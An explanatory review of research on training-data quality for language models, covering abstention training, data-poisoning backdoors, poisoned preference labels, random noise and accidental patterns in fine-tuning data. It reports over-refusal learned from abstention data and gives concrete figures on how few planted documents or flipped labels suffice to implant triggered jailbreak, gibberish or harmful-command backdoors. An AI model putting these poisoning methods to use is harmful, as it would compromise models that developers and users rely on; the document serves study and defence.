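The main objection is that a model may learn when to refuse from the wrong cue. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 examples. Some were multiple-choice questions with too little context to answer, where the correct choice was the letter for "unknown". Rath then gave the model answerable science questions with an added option, "Cannot be determined". The model chose that option 3% of the time when its training data included no unanswerable questions, 63% when they made up 1% of the data, and 95% when they made up 7%. Its accuracy was mostly normal without the extra option, so it had learned to choose the option whenever it appeared.

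These results show no safe threshold. In separate runs on a harder science test, the model chose the option 16% of the time when the share was 0.1%, or about 50 examples, and 39% at 0.5%, compared with 6% for the control. The two sets of runs used different example formats and hardware, so their results do not form a single curve. Format mattered more than quantity, since a model trained with a 5% share in mixed formats chose the option just 5% of the time. But that model also lost its original pattern of justified refusals.

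Deciding which questions are unanswerable is also difficult. When Song and colleagues checked a sample of the rewritten problems by hand, they judged 87% of o3-mini's versions sound, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. The unsound ones were often still solvable, and rewarding a model for refusing to answer a solvable problem is an ordinary false positive. If 10% of the training problems are rewritten and 13% of those are unsound, up to 1.3% of the training set has this fault.

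"I don't know" is also seldom the most useful response to train for. Tong and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for asking for the missing premise, 0.6 for an answer with the unknown left as a variable, 0.3 for declining, and −1 for silently inventing a value. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 91.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 88.0% when trained simply to decline and 93.9% when trained only on solvable problems. It also scored slightly higher on incomplete problems than the model trained to decline (51.7 compared with 48.7), though the scoring ranked responses in the same order as the rewards. Declining appeared early in training, while asking and conditional answers developed more gradually.

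The target answers for ambiguous and incomplete questions can stay the same from one model to the next, but developers have to repeat the labelling for each new model when questions depend on what the model knows. If a small model does not know where Benedict is, an example that correctly teaches it to say so would teach a later model that does know to withhold the answer.

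## Planted documents: when the number matters more than the share

In most of the experiments so far, the share and the number of bad examples rose together. Research on data poisoning has varied them separately. In a poisoning attack, someone plants bad examples in the training data, often to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. About the same number of bad documents is enough to create a simple backdoor however much clean data there is, but the share still matters for damage to ordinary performance.

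### From percentages to counts

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which is about 0.27% of Dolma, a public data set for training language models. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally train larger models on more. If an attacker always needed 0.1%, larger models would be harder to poison, because the attacker would have to plant far more text.

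Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the data sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination of model size, data set size and number of poisoned documents.

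The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor failed. The table shows what share of the training data 250 documents make up, and how many documents would make up 0.1%, based on the average document length of 1,680 tokens.

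| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The threshold for this backdoor therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, but the experiment tested no counts in between, so it doesn't show how sharp the threshold is. Measurements during training also support the idea that the count matters, because models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

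Larger models had more clean data to dilute the poisoned documents, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects may have cancelled out. The pretraining runs only partly separate these effects, because the amount of data varied at most fourfold for a given model size.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning experiments varied the data a hundredfold with the model held constant. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, using data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula for the share of triggered requests that the model complied with, where n is the total number of examples and b the number of poisoned ones:

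success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^b)

With 10,000 examples, the formula gives a success rate of 11% for 10 poisoned examples, 55% for 20 and 78% for 30. The success rate rises along an S-shaped curve, without a sudden step. To reach 50%, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples in a data set of 1,000 and about 20 in one of 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in data adds only about three. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit their results about as well, so this one is unreliable for much larger data sets.

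They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. It did so more than 80% of the time once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the total was 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The number needed depended more on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With 1,000 examples in total, 20 poisoned ones were enough at the highest learning rate, but 90 were needed at a rate 16 times lower. The figure of 250 documents from the pretraining experiment therefore doesn't apply to every training setup.

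### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

A likely explanation is that clean data almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does not counteract the backdoor. Suppose a simple model adds up a weight for each feature of its input, and one feature is the presence of the trigger. Examples without the trigger don't change that feature's weight, so only the poisoned examples do, and they all push it in the same direction.

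Developers train models on small batches of examples, so a poisoned document has its effect when the model trains on its batch. If the batch size stays the same, a larger data set means more batches, but the extra ones don't change the trigger's weight. The total change to that weight then depends on the number of poisoned documents.

Correct answers to the same question can outweigh an ordinary wrong answer, and a larger data set normally contains more correct answers. But only the poisoned documents contain the trigger, so no other examples counter their effect on triggered inputs, even if those documents are a millionth of the data set.

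If this explanation is right, the share should matter again when the trigger also occurs in clean text. If 250 poisoned documents contain a phrase that also occurs in 10,000 clean ones, they make up 2.4% of the documents with that phrase. In a corpus ten times as large, with 100,000 such clean documents, they would make up 0.25%. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of probability density, showing that triggered examples dominate a classifier's predictions most easily where clean examples are sparse.

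### Testing the explanation

The most direct test used preference labels. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reversed some of the labels in a set of about 42,500 pairs of answers, so that training favoured the more harmful answer. When they also added a trigger to the affected prompts, reversing a random 4 to 5% of the labels made the model noticeably more harmful. Without a trigger, the reversed labels contradicted the correct labels on similar prompts, and the researchers report effects when 25 to 50% of the labels were reversed. Random reversals with a trigger did more harm than even carefully chosen reversals without one.

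Souly and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved during training. They took copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text and trained each on poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three learned to switch to German after about four poisoned batches, so the amount of clean text they had already seen made no visible difference.

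The same experiments show that the number of poisoned examples in each batch also matters. When Souly and colleagues packed more of them into each batch, the model needed more in total. They hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Four fully poisoned Pythia batches contain about 4,000 examples but produce only four updates, whereas 250 scattered documents produce up to 250.

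Clean data also have some effect on backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. In Llama, it almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. Clean fine-tuning can also make a backdoor harder to plant afterwards. When the poisoned examples came at the end of training, Llama needed more of them after 10,000 harmless examples than after 1,000. A real network uses the same weights for many inputs, so training on one kind of text can disturb what it has learned about another.

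This forgetting must be slow in pretraining. With 250 planted documents scattered at random, one appeared on average every 48 million tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's training data, and every billion tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's. The backdoor persisted across these gaps in both models.

The Llama experiment is a weaker test than it appears. Refusals of harmful requests oppose the backdoor most directly, and Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many of these as poisoned examples. The data that grew a hundredfold were harmless requests. The German experiment doesn't have this problem because all its clean examples were English questions with English answers.

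*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Clean examples did not prevent the backdoor, but they taught the model not to use it when the trigger was absent. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often showed the behaviour without the trigger.

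### What the theory explains

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a mathematical reason why such small shares can work. They solve a model with a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes, and calculate how strong a trigger must be to succeed when a share π of one class is poisoned. If the neuron can only weigh fixed features, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). If it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the strength grows only as π^(−1/4). With the learned feature, reducing the share a hundredfold requires a trigger about 3 times as strong, instead of 10 times.

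This makes small shares less of an obstacle, but it does not predict a constant count. The share falls by a factor of 22 from the smallest to the largest model in the table. Under the second formula, the trigger would have to be about twice as strong, but Souly and colleagues did not strengthen theirs. The mathematical model also assumes unlimited data, so it cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share.

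### Damage to ordinary performance

A backdoor is an added behaviour, and a model can acquire one while still learning the intended behaviour well. A poisoned Pythia model's accuracy on seven standard tests was within 1 percentage point of the original's. The result is also compatible with Kearns and Li's limit on malicious errors, because that limit concerns the error rate on ordinary inputs, which almost never contain the trigger. The 250-document result is therefore not evidence that 250 contradictory examples would stop a large model from learning what its developer intended.

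In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how poisoned data affects ordinary performance. They trained language models on text with different shares of poison and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of models trained without poison. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law, approximately C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share, so it rose smoothly with no threshold. Both C and a were larger in larger models and changed during training.

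The exponent a determines whether the first bad examples do more or less harm than later ones. With a = 1, harm is proportional to the share of bad examples. Halder and colleagues prove that a should generally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the share and training reaches the best solution for clean data. Doubling the share from 1% to 2% would then quadruple the harm, and very small shares would do almost no harm.

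Their experiments gave exponents that were not whole numbers, which they explain with a model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples protects the learner from poison but also discards some of that information. For one setting of the model, the exponent a is 0.6 when data are limited relative to the number of parameters and 1.33 when they are plentiful. Doubling the share multiplies the harm by about 1.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. It is still a hypothesis that language models lose performance for this reason.

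*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that results similarly depend on the poisoned share in a solvable model of backdoors. When trigger strength is fixed, a larger poisoned share makes the learner follow the intended rule less closely and can either strengthen or weaken the backdoor.

### Harder behaviours and later training

Behaviours more complex than writing gibberish or switching languages seem to need more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor had to still make the agent run a harmful command after several stages of clean training. They gave each agent 32 attempts per task and counted the attack as successful if the agent ran the command at least once.

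With 0.1% poison and the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the success rate was 13% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion. All three models were trained on the same data, so larger models seem to learn more from the same poison. With the less effective trigger, the largest model's success rate averaged only 10.5%.

The researchers also tested smaller shares of planted documents, using the less effective trigger in the largest model. In single runs, the success rate was 20% at a share of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The smallest share was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, yet it had almost no effect even with 32 attempts. The total amount of data never changed, so the results cannot show whether the count or the share matters for this behaviour. These models were also smaller than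 the largest ones that Souly and colleagues trained, so it remains unknown whether the number of documents needed stays nearly constant above 13 billion parameters.

Later training can remove some backdoors. Souly and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that had learned from 90 or 180 poisoned examples to switch to German when given a trigger. Fine-tuning these models on about 100 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The new examples did not contain the trigger, but they countered the switch to German much more directly than ordinary English conversation did. Other backdoors are more persistent. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models, although the researchers had planted them after pretraining.

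The count of 250 refers to documents that reach the model. This can differ from the number an attacker publishes, because developers filter and sample the web before training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a method of estimating how much planted content survives this process, and concluded that public comment sections are a feasible route into the training data.

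### Poisoned preference labels

Studies of preference labels still report poison as a share, and the share an attacker needs depends on how the developer uses the labels. In one method, the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer trains the language model on the labelled pairs of answers, without a reward model.

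Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that a reward model is easy to poison. Without poison, it identified the safer of two answers about 75% of the time. When they added a trigger to the prompts in 0.5% of the training pairs (212 pairs) and reversed the labels on those pairs, its accuracy on triggered prompts fell to 44%. Poisoning 4% of the pairs lowered it to about 30%, and higher shares made little further difference. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger hardly changed, even with 10% of the pairs poisoned.

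This curve has no threshold, since the first 0.5 per cent did more than twice as much damage as the next 3.5 per cent. The effect is roughly log-linear, so each doubling of the share adds about the same harm. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that PoisonBench, a benchmark for poisoned preference data, showed the same pattern across many models.

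It took about 5% poisoned data to carry the backdoor from the reward model into the language model. As with Egashira and colleagues' rare trigger phrases, training can reinforce a harmful answer only if the language model happens to produce one. Rando and Tramèr found that less poisoned data was enough when training ran longer or the attack covered only one harmful topic.

DPO doesn't face this obstacle, because the harmful answers are already in the training pairs. The table shows how Pathmanathan and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B changed with the share of reversed labels. After the model had trained for five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5.

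| Reversed labels | Harm rating, random pairs | Harm rating, most influential pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.3 |

When the wrong labels are on randomly chosen pairs, harm stays level until their share reaches 1% and is higher at 4%. When they are on the most influential pairs, most of the rise comes between 0.1% and 0.5%. Within one data set, the share at which harm appears can therefore differ several-fold depending on which labels are wrong. Accidental errors are unlikely to fall mainly on the most influential pairs, so the random column is the better guide to them, but only if they share a distinctive cue.

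*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods. In supervised fine-tuning, replacing 2% of the refusals (90 examples) with harmful answers to triggered requests produced a success rate above 90%. For DPO, reversing 1.5% of the labels produced a success rate of 92.8%, and reversing 2% produced 100%. Poisoning 5% of the labels for a reward model had almost no effect on the language model after PPO. Rando and Tramèr succeeded with about 5%, but in their main experiments the earlier fine-tuning had also included the poisoned data.

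That difference may matter because Sanderson and colleagues found that poison at one training stage can revive a backdoor planted at an earlier one. Clean DPO or PPO reduced the success rate of a backdoor planted during fine-tuning to nearly zero. But when they poisoned 0.5% of the refusals and then 1% of the DPO labels, the success rate was 100%. With PPO, poisoning either stage alone didn't work, but poisoning both largely did in all but the smallest model.

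None of these three studies varied the size of the preference data set while keeping the number of bad labels constant. They all used the same data set, in which 1% is about 425 labels. If triggered preferences depend on the number of bad labels rather than their share, as backdoors did in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, poisoning a larger data set would take a smaller percentage than these studies found.

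## What cleaning or corrupting large data sets does

Developers who clean web text, preference labels or instruction data usually don't know exactly which examples are bad, unlike researchers who poison a data set themselves. For much of this material, nobody could say what the correct version would be. Researchers study such data by corrupting it further, diluting it or filtering it. Random corruption mostly does gradual harm, although enough of it can make training collapse. The sharpest thresholds are in how much correct data a model needs, and a language model may learn nothing from facts that make up too small a share of its training text.

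### Facts that are too rare to learn

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of fictional people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They counted a fact as learned if the model correctly completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

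A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 10 to 25% of its training text. Its accuracy began to climb only when the share exceeded about 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%. Similar jumps appeared when the share stayed constant and the model's size increased, and when exercises on calculating the slope of a line replaced the biographies.

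Longer training hardly helped. At a share of 20%, both models still had near-zero accuracy after seeing every biography at least 200 times. For these facts, the share of the training data matters more than the absolute number of examples, but Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. One likely reason is that a simple backdoor takes up much less of a model's capacity than hundreds of thousands of biographies.

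Gu and colleagues compare a trained model to a knapsack with limited room. Storing one more piece of a biography improves the model's predictions by an amount that depends on how often that fact appears, and this gain stays the same until the model has stored every biography. The gain from web text shrinks as the model learns more of it, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. A small model gains more by using its next unit of capacity for web text, so it stores no biographies. Once a model is large enough that the gain from web text falls below the gain from biographies, it uses all its extra capacity for biographies until it has stored them all.

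If the loss on web text (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) falls with capacity M as M^(−α), the lowest share at which the model learns the facts is proportional to

1 / (p · M^(α+1))

where p is how often each fact appears within the curated source. Gu and colleagues measured α at about 0.28, which means that a model ten times as large should be able to learn facts about 19 times as rare. When they varied the frequency of the biographies, the figure was about 14.

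Their theorem also implies that the transition is narrow. Suppose storing all the facts would take 10% of a model's capacity. If the model starts to learn them at a share of 1%, it has learned them all by about 1.14%. For a fixed set of facts, this range narrows further as the model grows, as in a phase transition.

The web text prevents the model from learning the biographies, without contradicting them, because the model gains more by learning other things. Repetitive advertising could compete for capacity in the same way, since it has patterns to learn. Purely random text has almost none, so by this account it would dilute both the biographies and the web text without changing the balance between them.

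The theory predicts that deleting correct data can help, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this. When they deleted a random 44% of the 1.28 million biographies but kept the biographies' total share of the training data the same, each remaining biography appeared more often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 40%. When they deleted only 37.5%, accuracy stayed near zero.

Thresholds are probably harder to see in real sources. Gu and colleagues point out that Wikipedia mixes simple and complicated facts, which may become learnable at different frequencies, so the total learned could rise smoothly. But they found signs of the same effect in the released Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Within these families, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the popularity required fell roughly as a power of model size. A developer who tests a curated source on a small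 model may therefore see no benefit, even though a larger model would learn a great deal from it.

### Random tokens in web text

Random errors harm language models much less than you would expect from their share of the training data. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Liu and Jin (2026) trained GPT-2 on web text in which up to half of the tokens it had to predict were random. They kept the amount of correct text constant. The model's loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. Image generators, by contrast, degraded catastrophically, they say.

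The loss is a logarithm, so an increase of 0.72 means that the model typically gave the right token about half as much probability as before. An ideal learner's loss would rise by almost as much, ln 2 or 0.69, because when half the targets are random and nothing indicates which, the best fit to the data gives half the probability to random tokens. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from reproducing the error rate in the data, and GPT-2 seems to have learned the language almost as well as it did from clean text.

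The image generators were diffusion models, which produce a picture of a requested class, such as a cat or a ship, by gradually removing noise. The table shows how often another network recognised the requested class in the picture. The last column shows how often it would do so if the generator reproduced the mix of right and wrong labels in its data.

| Wrong labels in training | Pictures that match the request | Expected from reproducing the mix |
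|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 9% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| 23% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| 33% | 57.9% | 62.7% |
| 50% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

The generators did somewhat worse than the figures in the last column, but their performance declined almost linearly, with no threshold. Much of the contrast with GPT-2 comes from the choice of measure. At temperature 1, the GPT-2 model trained on 50% random tokens would also produce a random token about half the time.

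Image classifiers give only their most probable answer, so wrong labels can cancel out, as in a majority vote. With half of the labels wrong, Liu and Jin's classifier got 45.9% of new images right on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 64.5% with clean labels. On the full data set, with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million images, wrong labels did not reduce accuracy (74.8%, compared with 73.8% with clean labels). Liu and Jin attribute the slight improvement to training for longer when they added errors.

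Random text does even less harm if it is separate from the good text. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, added sequences of random tokens to GPT-2's training data. When these made up 20% of the data, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. By the calculation above, scattering the same share of random targets among the words would raise it by about 8%. A model can use the preceding tokens to distinguish gibberish from ordinary text and keep its predictions for the two separate, much as Dubiński and colleagues' models kept their bad behaviour in code separate from their behaviour in chat.

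A model's loss does not always predict how useful the model will be. Ru and colleagues found that noise concentrated on a narrow range of tokens raised the loss less than evenly spread noise did, but average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was lower (69.8% compared with 71.1%). The accuracy difference disappeared when they used a different kind of classifier on top of the model, so this is weak evidence that noise does damage the loss doesn't reflect.

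### Noise that makes training collapse

Liu and Jin's GPT-2 failed to converge with the usual training settings when a third or more of the targets were random. It converged after they increased the batch size, twofold when a third of the targets were random and twelvefold when half were. Larger batches average out more of the random errors in each update.

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, studied such failures by inserting random tokens into web text and training 20 models with different random seeds in each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No run on clean text diverged. Among models with 540 million parameters, none diverged at 30% noise, some but not all did at levels between 30% and 70%, and all did at 70%.

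Each run either collapses or recovers, but the probability of collapse rises over a wide range of noise levels. An experimenter who trained one model at each level could find a threshold almost anywhere between 30% and 70% noise. Zhang and colleagues show four runs of a larger model at 15% noise that differed only in their seeds, and two of them diverged.

The kind of noise matters as much as its share. Drawing the random tokens from a set of five caused far more collapses than drawing them from the full vocabulary of 200,000, which may explain why Ru and colleagues saw no collapses. The choice of the five tokens made almost no difference. Real web noise can also be limited to a few tokens, as in hexadecimal strings, which contain only digits and a few letters.

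Larger models collapsed more often, especially deeper ones. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise. Size therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of threshold, because larger models can learn rarer facts but their training is more easily destabilised by noise. Zhang and colleagues tested models only up to 5.2 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far this trend continues.

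This threshold is easy to remove with QK-layernorm, a standard technique that rescales the numbers a transformer uses to compute attention. Zhang and colleagues found that it prevented every collapse in the 540-million-parameter models, even at 70% noise. Noise still did gradual harm, since among the runs that stayed stable without QK-layernorm, those with more noise had a higher loss on clean text.

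They also found that they could use maximum attention scores to tell noise from another common cause of collapse, a learning rate that is too high. At step 1,000, the scores were between about 1,800 and 4,000 in unstable settings with noisy data, and above 4,000 when the learning rate was the cause.

### Removing text that later training needs

Filtering can remove examples that a model needs to recognise bad behaviour. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with many abusive posts. They then tried to make the models less toxic with either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

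| 4chan text in pretraining | Toxicity after supervised fine-tuning | Toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

Before DPO, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained only on clean text (49.5 compared with 41.4). After DPO, it was much less toxic than the clean-text model. The pattern was the same with supervised fine-tuning, but the differences were small. A developer who compared the models only before DPO would wrongly conclude that filtering out the 4chan text makes the final model less toxic.

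Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity interferes with other abilities. They tested this by finding the direction in each model's internal activity that best indicated toxic text and steering the model away from it. With weak steering, toxicity fell to 16.3 in the model trained with 10% 4chan text and to 36.3 in the one trained without it, while general prediction worsened by almost the same amount in both. Strong steering reduced toxicity further, but harmed general prediction more in the model trained with 4chan text.

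With steering, toxicity was lowest when toxic posts made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the model trained on clean text alone. The exact figure is uncertain because Li and colleagues trained each mixture only twice and tested one model size. Toxic posts, unlike wrong answers, are genuine examples of a category the model is later supposed to avoid, so the result doesn't suggest that adding factual errors would help. It is closer to the finding that models need some unanswerable questions to learn when to decline.

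### How often preference labels are wrong

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published estimates of how often preferences differ from reference judgements. On a set of general chat questions, 19 to 37% of crowd workers' preferences differed, as did 15 to 34% of language models' preferences. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's widely used preference data set, HH-RLHF, are wrong.

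A disagreement rate is different from an error rate. If two annotators each make independent mistakes at rate q, they disagree on a share 2q(1 − q) of the pairs, so a disagreement rate of 30% corresponds to an error rate of about 18% each. Some disagreements are not errors, because the two answers are equally good or suit different people. Such a pair is an ill-posed example, and more careful annotation would not produce a right label for it.

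Random errors weaken a preference without reversing it, provided that fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Suppose a share P of judges prefers answer A to answer B, and a share q of the labels is then flipped at random. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) gives a formula for the recorded preference that simplifies to

(1 − q)P + q(1 − P) = 1/2 + (1 − 2q)(P − 1/2)

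Flipping a share q of the labels at random multiplies the majority's lead over an even split by 1 − 2q. If 80% of judges prefer A and 20% of the labels are flipped, 68% of the recorded labels favour A, so the lead falls from 30 percentage points to 18. The same factor appears in Angluin and Laird's argument, and here too, offsetting it takes about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels.

### What happens as the error rate rises

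Gao and colleagues varied the error rate from 5 to 50% in experiments on summarisation and dialogue. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, corrupted them, and trained a smaller language model on the corrupted preferences with DPO. They then measured how often the reward model preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before DPO.

Below an error rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45%, and made the model worse at 50%. The curve resembles the one a majority vote over a moderate number of sightings would produce, although a 30-point drop over 10 points of errors is still much more gradual than a sudden failure.

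Im and Li derived a similar shape for DPO and related methods. They treat the training examples as two clusters of points, one for each preferred response, and consider training that stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are well separated, the error on new examples stays near zero until the flip rate comes close to one half. The gap between that point and one half shrinks roughly as √(log N/N), where N is the number of examples, so more data makes accuracy drop later and more steeply. If the clusters overlap more, keeping the error near zero at the same flip rate takes many more examples.

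Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between random flips, errors concentrated on pairs of similar quality, and errors from adding random noise to the scores. They conclude that the error rate matters more than the type. This cannot be true of errors in general, because none of these three types favoured a feature such as length or flattery, and in poisoned preference data, where the errors share a trigger, a few per cent can be enough to cause harm. Learning in their experiment was also easier than learning from people, because a single network had produced all the correct preferences and could be expected to judge consistently.

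### Correcting for wrong preferences

If a developer knows the flip rate q, the training loss can take it into account. Conservative DPO adds up the loss for the recorded label and the loss for the opposite label, weighted by 1 − q and q. This keeps the model from becoming too certain of any one label, but the result is still biased. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) removes the bias on average with a different combination:

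[(1 − q) × loss for the recorded label − q × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2q)

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on the correct label. It tolerated noise better than ordinary DPO in experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's preference data. But dividing by 1 − 2q, where q is the share of wrong labels, also magnifies chance variation, fivefold when 40% of the labels are wrong. The correction cannot remove systematic errors because it treats every label as equally likely to be wrong.

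Gao and colleagues found that discarding the labels that seemed least reliable helped with some kinds of noise, but that stronger regularisation (settings that limit how closely the model fits its data) did not help and sometimes made performance worse.

### Instruction data and accidental patterns

Developers also clean the demonstrations that teach a model to follow instructions. The best-known argument for small, carefully chosen sets is *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou and colleagues turned a 65-billion-parameter language model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. They chose answers that were good and similar in style, so their result does not show whether quality or consistency mattered more. Selecting examples by difficulty raises a similar problem, because harder questions tend to need longer answers, which makes the effects of difficulty and length hard to separate.

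*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that uneven data can do harm even when every answer is reasonable. When developers combine many data sets, each meant to teach one behaviour, a model can learn to associate a behaviour with an accidental feature of the data set that teaches it, such as a phrase or a format.

An automated search found such behaviour in leading models of late 2025, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no to "Is 5+8=13?" and then gave 13 as the correct sum. Its answers also depended on wording in unexpected ways. It rejected "Is 2+5=7?" every time but never rejected "2+5=7?". The search was designed to find these failures, so they are not typical of ordinary use.

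The training data of those models are not public, so Murray and colleagues traced the causes in Tülu 3, an open model with published data. About 250 of its 940,000 fine-tuning examples (less than 0.03%) corrected false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. All of these examples taught the right answer, but Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims in the same format. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

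To test the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples. Removing the examples made the models reject fewer true claims, as did keeping them and adding correctly answered true claims in the same format. The models still rejected over 90% of false claims in every case. This fits the explanation for backdoors, in which a few examples are enough because hardly any other data contain the cue.

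Such patterns can also affect test scores. One of Tülu 3's mathematics data sets contained far more questions in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, than the others did, and many of its answers used a Python tool that the finished model did not have. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX formatting to other questions, the model invented results from that tool 50% more often and its accuracy fell. The habit persisted after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Similar patterns also appeared in the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, so increasing model size doesn't necessarily prevent them.

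### Why cleaning experiments are hard to interpret

When cleaning a data set improves a model, the cleaning has usually changed several things at once. Suppose a filter removes 30% of the answers on a programming forum because they look wrong. It may also remove most of the short answers and those about unusual programming languages. The remaining set is smaller, covers fewer topics and has a more uniform style, and each change can affect the model.

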